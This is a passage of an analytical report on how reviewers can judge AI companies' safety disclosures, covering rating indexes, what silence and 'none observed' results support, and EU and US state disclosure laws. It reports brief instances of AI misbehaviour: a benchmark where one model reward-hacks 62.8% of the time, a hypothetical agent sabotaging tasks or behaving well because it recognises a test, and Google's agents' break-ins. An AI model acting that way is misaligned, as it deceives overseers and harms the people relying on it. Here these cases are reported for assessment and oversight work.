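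Delaying publication can also make a report much less useful. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. If outside assessors had to wait two months to publish their findings on a company releasing models at that pace, customers would learn about a flaw after the company had replaced the model. A short delay is reasonable when the report describes a weakness that attackers could use and the company is still fixing it.

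Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, so readers can't assume that every outside assessment of Claude meets the standard of METR's.

METR now works inside Anthropic and OpenAI and has reviewed two Nova models for Amazon. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* acknowledges METR's feedback on the framework, which METR later helped to apply. This experience lets METR compare companies in a way that few others can. But its growing role also means that if its methods fail to detect some kind of risk, several leading developers may overlook it too.

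Amazon let Chatterbox test early checkpoints of the Nova 2 models, but the firm's job didn't include examining Amazon's decisions. An assessor with access like METR's at Anthropic could ask Amazon when it learned that Lite helped people plan radiological attacks, whether the filters were on during the uplift study, and what its managers knew about Ergo's abilities when they decided to release the weights.

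## How should reviewers treat missing information?

A reviewer who reads an entire system card and finds no mention of an uplift study can score the study as absent, record it as unknown or ask the company whether it ran one.

Scoring undisclosed practices as absent is simple and gives every company a reason to publish. But a company that ran a careful study and kept it private gets the same score as one that ran none. Recording the study as unknown avoids that mistake, but it can favor companies that disclose less. Suppose Heron's developer discloses ten safety practices, six of them good, while a rival discloses only its best two. If the reviewer scores only the disclosed practices, Heron's developer gets 60% and the rival gets 100%. Asking the company can bring out new facts, but the reviewer usually can't check the answers, and if the company doesn't reply, she must still choose between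 the other two options.

The best way to score missing information depends on what the rating is for. Stanford's transparency index measures what companies disclose, not how good their models are, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out, so a zero for undisclosed information is accurate there. The zero becomes misleading when readers take it as a fact about what the company does.

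### Grading the safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. All twelve had pledged at the 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework, and then did. Alibaba had done neither, so it got no score.

SaferAI scored companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. The groups cover how a company identifies risks, how it measures them and decides which are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who makes and checks the decisions. Semafor explains that a score of 0% on a criterion means the company doesn't mention the practice in its framework, and 100% means its treatment is exemplary. Vague promises ("we may consider") score lower than firm ones.

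The raters read only the frameworks. They left out system cards and research papers because companies publish very different amounts of these, and because a card may describe something the company did only once. Amazon therefore couldn't earn any points for its uplift study with nearly 800 people.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
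| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 20–21% | 20% |
| Anthropic (highest overall) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |

These scores look very low partly because SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would still score only 54%.

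SaferAI gave Amazon partial credit on one criterion where its framework lacked detail. The criterion is whether independent experts have validated a company's risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI model could lead to harm. For a high mark, the experts must be accountable for their opinion of the final risk models. Amazon commits in its framework to partnering with governments, experts and other companies to improve its awareness of threats. SaferAI scored this 25% because Amazon doesn't explain who these outsiders are or how they would validate the risk models.

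The criterion is worth two points out of 100 (0.20 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.02), because it makes up 20% of the score for risk modelling, which makes up 40% of the score for identifying risks, which makes up 25% of the total. Amazon got half a point, and full marks would have raised its total from 18% to about 19%.

SaferAI gave Amazon 25% on its criterion for outside validation of risk models, but outsiders may have validated all of Amazon's models or none. Google scored zero on the same criterion, which on SaferAI's scale means that its framework contains nothing on the subject. If the raters had treated the missing information as unknown and left the criterion out, Google's score for risk modelling would have risen from 13% to about 17%.

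Google also lost marks for becoming less specific. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils that could review decisions, and version 3.0 replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may meet as before, but outsiders no longer know which body to ask about when they want to check whether a release was approved.

Google's two-point lead over Amazon and Microsoft means little. Moving a criterion worth two points from 25% to 50%, the next step on the scale, changes the total by half a point, so four such judgements would close the gap. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable raters could disagree about where one step ends and the next begins. The scores are also becoming outdated. Microsoft got 75% for the frequency of its evaluations because it had committed to repeating them at least every six months. Under the 2026 version of its framework, Microsoft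 repeats a deeper assessment only if the risk changes materially.

Other raters have given Microsoft very different marks. In an older review of companies' AI safety policies, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave it 75%. In July 2025 AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard that also covers safety research and preparation for attacks by powerful adversaries, gave it 3%. The scores differ largely because the raters asked different questions and gave different weight to what Microsoft hadn't published. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the list of questions behind it.

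### The AI Safety Index and the companies it leaves out

For the Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Google DeepMind got a C (2.01 points, where an A is worth 4) and Alibaba Cloud got a D− (0.87). No company did better than a C+. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon or Alibaba's release of Qwen4-Max without a card.

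In April the institute sent the nine companies 35 questions. Five replied, including Google, but Alibaba did not. Taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators, so the experts could mark Alibaba down for not replying.

The experts used their own judgement about information that was still missing, and they differed in how they treated it. Alibaba got an F for risk assessment because it gave them little or nothing to assess, so missing information counted as failure in that area. Some experts found too little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. Because the institute averages the grades and keeps each expert's marks confidential, readers can't tell how much of a low grade comes from evidence of poor practice and how much from a lack of evidence. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish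 poor transparency from poor practice.

The index also dropped some questions. It has no indicator for how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. That is sensible, since an indicator on which every company scores zero can't distinguish between them. But it also means that if no company discloses anything about a subject, the index leaves that subject out and none of them loses points for the omission.

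The index doesn't include Amazon or Microsoft. The institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on the Arena leaderboard in April 2026 and by their continued investment in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It doesn't explain why it left out the two cloud providers, but their own models probably ranked too low. These criteria are reasonable for an index of the most capable developers, but it is odd that Mistral, the French company that came last with 0.33 points, gets a detailed public review while two of the world's largest sellers of AI get none.

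When the institute leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, the public loses their survey answers as well as their grades. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), a press release on the previous edition, Cumming credits the survey with giving the public critical new information. This year's questions covered whistleblowing, the use of unreleased models inside the company, and the financial ties between a company and its outside testers. Amazon and Microsoft have disclosed little on the last two subjects, but the institute didn't ask either company these questions.

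Leaving Amazon out of the index also gives readers a slightly distorted picture of the industry. The Future of Life Institute reports that none of the nine companies ran uplift trials with people on the flagship models it reviewed, and one expert called this a serious gap. Six months earlier, Amazon had published the results of such a trial on Nova 2.0 Lite. That model wasn't a flagship, so the statement would still be true if the index included Amazon. But the experts could have cited Amazon's trial as proof that a developer can run one, and asked about its radiological result.

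### When silence is a bad sign

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that when sellers know the quality of their products and can prove it for free, buyers can treat silence as a sign of the worst quality. Suppose 100 sellers have products whose quality runs from 1 to 100. If none of them publishes proof, buyers will assume that every product is average, at about 50, so every seller above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent sellers are all in the bottom half and expect a quality of about 25, which gives the sellers between 25 and 50 a reason to publish. This continues until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain by publishing.

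Applied to Heron, the argument is that a developer with a reassuring uplift study would publish it, so one that publishes nothing probably has bad news. It depends on conditions AI companies often don't meet.

Silence about a result is a sign of bad news only if the developer had little other reason to withhold it. A developer with good results may keep them private because they contain dangerous details, help a competitor or give someone grounds to sue. These risks vary a great deal from fact to fact. Stating which version of Heron the testers used, and whether the filters were on, carries almost no risk, so silence about those facts is much more suspicious than silence about which steps in making a pathogen the model explained well.

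The economists' argument also assumes that readers can trust what a company publishes, because a bad seller can't fake the proof. A careful developer gains little by writing that its model "performed strongly" if a careless one can write it as easily.

Readers also have to know that the company has a result. A company may be silent because it never ran an uplift study, or because it ran one and disliked the outcome. Microsoft removed this doubt for MAI-Thinking-1 by stating that such tests were out of scope. That statement is less reassuring than a good result, but more useful to a reviewer than silence.

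Finally, customers have to notice that a result is missing and care about it. If most of them choose a model by its price and coding scores, a developer loses few sales by leaving out its biology tests. Customers also have to agree on what a good result is, and for some abilities they don't. A company that wants to find flaws in its own software is attracted to a model with a high hacking score, but someone who is thinking about attackers is worried by it.

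A reviewer can work out how much these conditions matter. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 80 of 100 developers test their models adequately and 20 don't. Of the adequate testers, 90% publish their results. Of the others, 30% publish something that looks similar. The silent developers are then 8 of the 80 adequate testers and 14 of the 20 others. If a reviewer knows only that a developer is silent, the chance that its testing was adequate is

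0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.22 ≈ 36%.

Silence has cut her confidence from 80% to 36%, which is a good reason to ask hard questions.

Suppose that the adequate testers worry about competitors and lawsuits, and only half of them publish. The silent group contains 40 adequate testers and the same 14 others, so the chance that a silent tester is adequate is 40/54, or about 74%, and her opinion has hardly changed. If adequate and inadequate testers published equally often, she could learn nothing from silence.

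In the first case, 72 of the 78 developers that do publish a card tested adequately, so a published card raises the chance of adequate testing from 80% to 92%. Only the details in the cards can help a reviewer find the six that tested badly.

Nobody knows the real publication rates, but reviewers can get some idea of them from a company's record. Amazon took about two months to publish its risk reports on Nova, so the lack of one on Ergo in the first week is almost no evidence of what Amazon found. If there is still no report in March 2027, its absence will be more informative, because Amazon will have broken its pattern. Even then, there would be several possible explanations, including that Amazon had decided to stop publishing such reports for all its models.

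### What "none observed" supports

System cards often contain a different kind of gap, in which the company looked for a problem and reports that it found none.

Suppose that, according to Heron's card, testers ran the model as an agent six times and observed no sabotage. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true sabotage rate p is 39%, found by solving (1 − p)^6 = 0.05. The testers would need 299 runs without observed sabotage to bring that limit below 1%.

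Even the 39% limit assumes that the testers would have noticed every act of sabotage. If they would catch only half, the limit rises to about 79%, because the 39% then covers only the half they would catch. The six runs may also provide less evidence than six independent ones. If they all start from the same prompt and Heron recognises it as a test, it may behave well each time for that same reason, and a seventh run with that prompt would add very little.

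From this result, a reviewer can largely rule out that Heron sabotages most of its tasks, provided the testers would have noticed sabotage. She can't conclude that sabotage is rare, and even a 1% rate would be alarming for an agent that runs thousands of tasks a day.

"No incidents reported" is even weaker evidence because it doesn't include the number of attempts. A company may have no whistleblowers because staff are free to complain but have no reason to, or because everyone is afraid. This is why the experts who found too little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had the stronger argument in the disagreement.

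### Do ratings reward paperwork?

Critics can fairly object that a company may raise its score by hiring a good writer, and SaferAI's results partly support them. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, ahead of Google, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. SaferAI discloses this, and the marks may be fair, but the case shows that it helps to know what the raters are looking for. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five SaferAI counts as leading the frontier. SaferAI suggests that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

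A company may not follow its own framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI accepts that by taking frameworks at face value, it may overrate companies that write good frameworks but act badly, and underrate companies that do the reverse. It adds that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits.

SaferAI replies that it chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a missing passage is itself a fault. It also argues that if a detailed promise exposes a company to legal trouble, the framework is providing the accountability it should. Siméon Campos, its chief executive, told Semafor that companies at first weren't even writing down their plans. He said that doing so was a big step, but that many plans are still far from adequate.

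The reply is convincing for precise promises. Readers could fault Microsoft for not publishing MAI-Thinking-1's risk classification only because it had promised to publish one for each model. The reply is much weaker for vague promises, which no conduct could clearly break, though the raters partly allow for this by giving vague wording lower scores. One of their most useful findings is that all twelve companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, a gap in commitments that good wording couldn't have hidden.

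Reviewers can also ignore the documents and test the models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. On a test of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

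Google's C in the AI Safety Index doesn't reveal either result, so a bank that wants an agent to read its customers' emails would learn more from the tracker. But the tracker can't show whether Google followed its own framework or what its testers found when they removed the safeguards. Documentation is still the main evidence on those questions, so it makes sense to grade it, as long as nobody treats the grade as a measure of how safe the models are.

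### What a thin card supports

Suppose Heron's card is two pages long. The table lists what a reviewer may infer from the card's contents and omissions.

| What she finds | What she may conclude | What she may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Below our threshold", without scores | Outsiders can't check the company's judgement | The judgement is wrong |
| Nothing about an uplift study | No published study supports the release | The company ran no study, or disliked the result |
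| A statement that the company ran no uplift study | The company released Heron without this evidence | Heron would help someone build a weapon |
| "None observed" in a stated number of runs | The rate is probably below the limit for that number, if the testers would have noticed | The rate is zero |
| A high refusal rate with the filters on | The whole service refused most of those prompts | Heron would refuse them without the filters |
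| No result that the company had promised to publish by now | The company broke its promise to publish | The company skipped the test |

The reviewer can give advice without first settling what the company did. A hospital that wants to use Heron with patient records can reasonably wait for better evidence, even if she thinks the testing was probably adequate, because a mistake would harm the hospital far more than a delay would. For a firm that wants help with advertising copy, the same card may be enough. In both cases she should keep her advice separate from her estimate, and write "the company has not shown that Heron is safe for this use" rather than "Heron is unsafe".

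A reviewer can also learn more from a company's silence if she asks something easy and harmless to answer, such as whether the filters were on during the biology tests. If she publishes the question, the date she sent it and any reply, the next reviewer will know whether the company declined to answer or nobody had asked.

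## What does the law require these providers to disclose?

Companies published most of the documents discussed so far voluntarily. But the European Union has required some disclosure about large AI models since August 2025, and California since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Whether any of these rules applies to a model depends on how much computing was used to train it, which Amazon and Google don't publish.

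### Voluntary promises

In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Microsoft traces its safety framework to these commitments, but they are voluntary, so critics who accused Google of breaking them over Gemini 2.5 Pro could do little beyond criticizing the company.

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they manage AI risks. The questionnaire grew out of the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 governments agreed on principles for advanced AI. Most of the questions are about a company's practices, so it can answer them without giving a test result for any model. Amazon mostly refers readers to its safety framework and its report on Nova Premier. Amazon says it provides information about the sources of its training data and points to its service cards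 and technical documentation, which name only broad kinds of source.

Microsoft's answers, from April 2025, are more informative. They describe a test system in which one AI model plays an attacker and another grades the replies, and Microsoft compares those grades with human ones. The company also concedes that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real settings. But it wrote the answers four months before releasing its first large in-house text model, so they contain no results for the MAI family. Microsoft promises to involve outside experts on severe risks only "as appropriate".

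### The rules at a glance

The laws measure training in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The number 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
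| Models covered | Above 10²³ operations; stricter duties above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Company size | Any | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Public | Summary of training data; sometimes summaries of the framework and risk report | Safety framework; summary of risk results at release | As in California, plus a list of developers | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report |
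| Officials only | Technical documentation; full framework and risk report | Risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days | Risks from internal use; incidents within 72 hours | Risks from internal use; incidents within 72 hours |
| Grounds for redaction | Security and commercial secrets | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | As in California | As in California |
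| Outside assessment | Required above 10²⁵, with two exemptions | Company discloses how far outsiders were involved | As in California | Independent audit every year |

### The European Union

The AI Act has two tiers of duties. In the lower tier, developers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and give companies that build on a model the information they need. Kennedys, a law firm, describes these duties as covering regulators, businesses and the public. The public mainly gets a summary of the training data, the kind of summary on which Nova 2 Lite got a C+. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about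 how to do this.

The Code of Practice sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the first 26 signatories, according to Kroet (2025), and all four appear on the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Alibaba, which is not on the list, must still obey the Act if it offers its models in the EU, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

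The AI Office receives far more than the public does. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the part of the Code on systemic risk, requires a signatory to assess a model fully before putting it on the market and to report to the AI Office on what it did. The signatory must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. An outside assessor would learn a great deal from such a forecast, but the Act's confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the office.

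A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and risk reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. A company that releases models as quickly as Google could use this exception often. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) only encouraged companies to consider publishing their technical documentation.

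The Code goes further than California or New York on outside testing. Developers of systemic-risk models must have independent outsiders evaluate them, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. The two exemptions are for models that are similarly safe or safer and for companies that looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The evaluator doesn't have to publish its findings, so the public may learn no more from a test under the Code than it did from the British government's check of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

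Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The AI Office can therefore already question Microsoft about MAI-Thinking-1 and Google about Gemini 4 Argon, but it cannot enforce the rules on Gemini 2.5 Pro until 2027.

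Ergo may be exempt from the Act's documentation duties because its weights are open. The exemption, which AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* refers to, covers models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. But Ergo's licence may be too restrictive to qualify, since larger companies need a contract with Amazon before they can sell access to the model.

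### California

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes. Its duties fall on whoever trains a model, so Amazon doesn't become responsible for Claude by offering it on Bedrock. The same catalogue can therefore contain some models whose developers must publish a safety report and others whose developers don't have to. The main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All four cloud providers are far larger, so whether these duties apply to them depends only on how much computing they use to train a model.

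These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company.

A company's duty to follow its own framework may matter more than the list of required disclosures, because it makes the company's promises enforceable. If a company promises to run an uplift study before releasing any covered model and doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have this duty, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. The duty also gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones.

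When a large developer releases a covered model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can put these in a system card. The law doesn't require the developer to report how many attempts the testers made, whether the filters were on or how well human experts did on the same test. A developer could probably comply by stating that the model stayed below every threshold and that no outsiders took part.

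The law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A human hacker who uses a model as an assistant doesn't clearly fit any of these. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have that kind of hacker in mind in their own cyberattack thresholds, so a company could leave much of its cyber testing out of the required report.

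Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly, so it apparently didn't require Google to report the May 2026 break-ins by its Gemini agents, as long as nobody was hurt, the damage stayed far below $1 billion and the agents didn't deceive Google.

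The office also receives summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that a company uses internally. The public can't obtain these or the incident reports through California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish an annual overview of incidents, without naming the companies. A developer can't punish staff who work on these risks for telling the attorney general about a serious danger or a breach of the law.

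A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. This helps a reviewer distinguish a study the developer withheld from one it never ran. But the rule doesn't cover details that the developer left out of its summary in the first place.

California doesn't require anyone to check the company's account. Earlier proposals in the state would have required third-party audits, according to the law firm Steptoe.

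### New York and Illinois

An earlier, more demanding State Senate version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to keep records of their tests with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". That is close to what an outside assessor needs, but it isn't in the final law, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers replaced much of the original text with language from California's law.

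The final text of New York's law, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still differs from California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to describe their safety practices "in detail". A second violation can cost $3 million. The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider adding requirements to publish information. If the office required developers to publish the number of attempts per test and the state of the filters, it could cover much of what California left out without a new law.

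From January, large developers of covered models must also register with the office, which will publish a list of them. Illinois will keep a similar list. The companies' own documents don't show whether they have trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. If Amazon registers, outsiders will know that it has done so for at least one model, but not which one. If a company isn't on the list, it may have no such model or may have failed to register.

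Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor must report any material departure from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls, and describe its methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy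 of the report. The state normally gets only the redacted copy as well.

An Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own rules. Suppose Heron's developer promises in its framework to finish an uplift study before release. The auditor can check the dates in the company's records, which no outsider can do today. But the law doesn't require the auditor to test Heron, so the developer could pass by following a weak framework.

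The law bars the auditor and the company from holding a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. It's unclear whether discounted cloud computing from Microsoft or Amazon would count as a financial interest.

Illinois also requires the summaries of risk results to be machine-readable. This would make it much easier to compare hundreds of models, provided companies include numbers in the summaries.

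### How much computing did the models need?

For a model of the usual kind, outsiders can estimate the computing used in the main training run with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 billion of them. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and learning from it takes about four more.

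Microsoft AI's technical paper gives both numbers needed for MAI-Thinking-1. With 30 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (35 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule leaves out some work, such as relating distant words in a long text, so the true figure could be closer to 7 × 10²⁴. Either way, the main run was below the EU's higher threshold and far below the American one.

For other models, the rule shows how many tokens would bring them to each threshold.

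| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ | Tokens in the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 35 billion | 48 trillion | 476 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Ergo | 55 billion | 30 trillion | 303 trillion | Not disclosed |
| MAI-Base-2 | 80 billion | 21 trillion | 208 trillion | Not disclosed |

Ergo could easily be on either side of the EU's threshold. If Amazon trained it on 25 trillion tokens, that took about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply. If Amazon used 35 trillion, training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the company must give the AI Office a full risk assessment. Ergo would have needed about ten times as many tokens as MAI-Thinking-1 to reach the American threshold in its main run, which seems unlikely. MAI-Base-2 probably exceeds the EU's threshold, since training it on 30 trillion tokens would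 take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

These estimates are lower bounds because later stages of training also count. SB 53 explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their grades. MAI-Thinking-1 would need another 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations to reach 10²⁵. If each further token takes about eight operations per active parameter, two to write it and six to learn from it, the model would have to write and learn from about 13 trillion tokens. That is a lot for a later stage, so MAI-Thinking-1 probably stayed below the threshold.

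Outsiders can't use parameter counts to estimate how much computing went into training Nova 2 and Gemini 4, because those counts aren't public. They could also estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run, but Amazon and Google don't publish those figures either. The EU requires developers to document the computing they used, but this documentation is meant for the AI Office, not the public.

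Even Microsoft doesn't always know how much computing other developers used to train their models. Its framework covers a model that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computing used in the original training. When it doesn't know that amount, it assumes 10²⁵ operations and applies the framework if the fine-tuning used more than a third of that. An outside assessor can't make a similar assumption to decide whether Amazon has broken the law.

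### What have the companies published under these laws?

Under California's SB 53, companies publish their safety frameworks and release reports on their own websites. The law doesn't set up a central register or require companies to label these documents as SB 53 disclosures, so it is often hard to tell which ones they published because of the law.

Microsoft gives the clearest account of why it changed its framework. In the February 2026 change log, it cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code as the background to that year's revisions, including the two added risks. It attributes its move to less frequent deeper assessments to emerging industry standards, not to the law.

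Tying the framework's scope to the laws makes it clearer, but the legal thresholds now influence what had been a voluntary promise. A model below all the thresholds may not be screened for severe risks under the framework, though Microsoft's general AI rules still apply.

SB 53 requires developers to publish the languages a covered model supports and any general restrictions on its use. The model card for MAI-Thinking-1 omits both, but that model is almost certainly too small for the law to cover.

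Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon contains the kinds of information California requires, including risk assessments, results and the role of outside testers. Its title, *Safety & Security Report*, also resembles the name of the Code's chapter on systemic risk, so Google probably wrote the report partly for the EU.

The timing is less clear, because vetted cyber defenders had Argon for 13 days before Google published the model card and probably the report. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Argon's training took more than 10²⁶ operations, which is likely for a model of its ability, the summaries were due on the day the defenders received it. Google could argue that the defenders were mainly evaluating Argon, but it advertised the model's ability to find and fix flaws in real software,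 which looks like ordinary use. Google may have published the required summaries somewhere else on the first day.

Amazon released Nova 2 Lite a month before SB 53 took effect, so the 56-day wait for the risk report couldn't have broken that law. For a covered model released today, Amazon would have to publish summaries of the results on the day of release, even if it called the release a preview. Its launch-day statement that Nova 2 was below all three thresholds might have met this requirement. But SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that already knew its model helped people plan radiological attacks would take a legal risk by publishing only the reassuring conclusion.

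Amazon's description of its tests on Ergo doesn't include the information about catastrophic risk that the law requires for larger models. This isn't a breach if Ergo was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as it probably was. If it was trained with more than 10²⁵, the AI Office should have a risk assessment that the public hasn't seen.

Outsiders don't know how much computing power Alibaba used for Qwen4-Max, so they can't tell whether releasing it without a model card broke California's law or the law didn't apply.

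### Should the law count computing, money or ability?

The amount of computing used in training has practical advantages as a threshold. A developer can calculate it before training starts and so know which duties will apply. More computing also tends to produce a more capable model, at least when developers use similar methods.

However, training methods improve. If Microsoft could repeat, at a larger scale, the fourfold reduction in computing that it claims for MAI-Base-2, it could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using 2.5 × 10²⁵, and California's law wouldn't apply to the new model. A small specialised model can also be more dangerous in its own field than a much larger general one.

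A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's chapter on systemic risk assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on what models can do.

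Rules based on company size protect small firms from costs that Amazon could easily afford, and revenue is easy to check for a listed company. But a small company can train a dangerous model, and California's legislators acknowledge in SB 53 that further laws may be necessary for that reason. New York's original test combined computing with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers then agreed to replace the cost test with the $500 million revenue test (Loring 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*). The cost test would have exempted increasingly strong models as computing got cheaper. The revenue test avoids this problem, but the change makes no difference to the cloud providers.

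A model's ability is closest to what the laws are meant to control, but someone has to measure it first, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. If a poor score on a biology test exempted a company from the law, the company would have a reason to test badly. An independent tester could reduce this problem, but someone would have to decide which models to test.

Combining a computing threshold with test results would work better. The law could require inexpensive tests for every model above a low threshold, then use the results to decide which models need uplift studies and outside evaluation. Microsoft's framework already works roughly like this. The law would also have to set minimum standards for the first round of tests, or a company could avoid the second by making little effort in the first.

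Outsiders need to be able to check whichever measure the law uses. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in SB 53, taking into account, among other factors, whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered. The state could require each developer to publish only whether a model is below 10²⁵ operations, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, or above. An assessor would then know which rules apply to Ergo, while competitors would learn very little from such a broad range.
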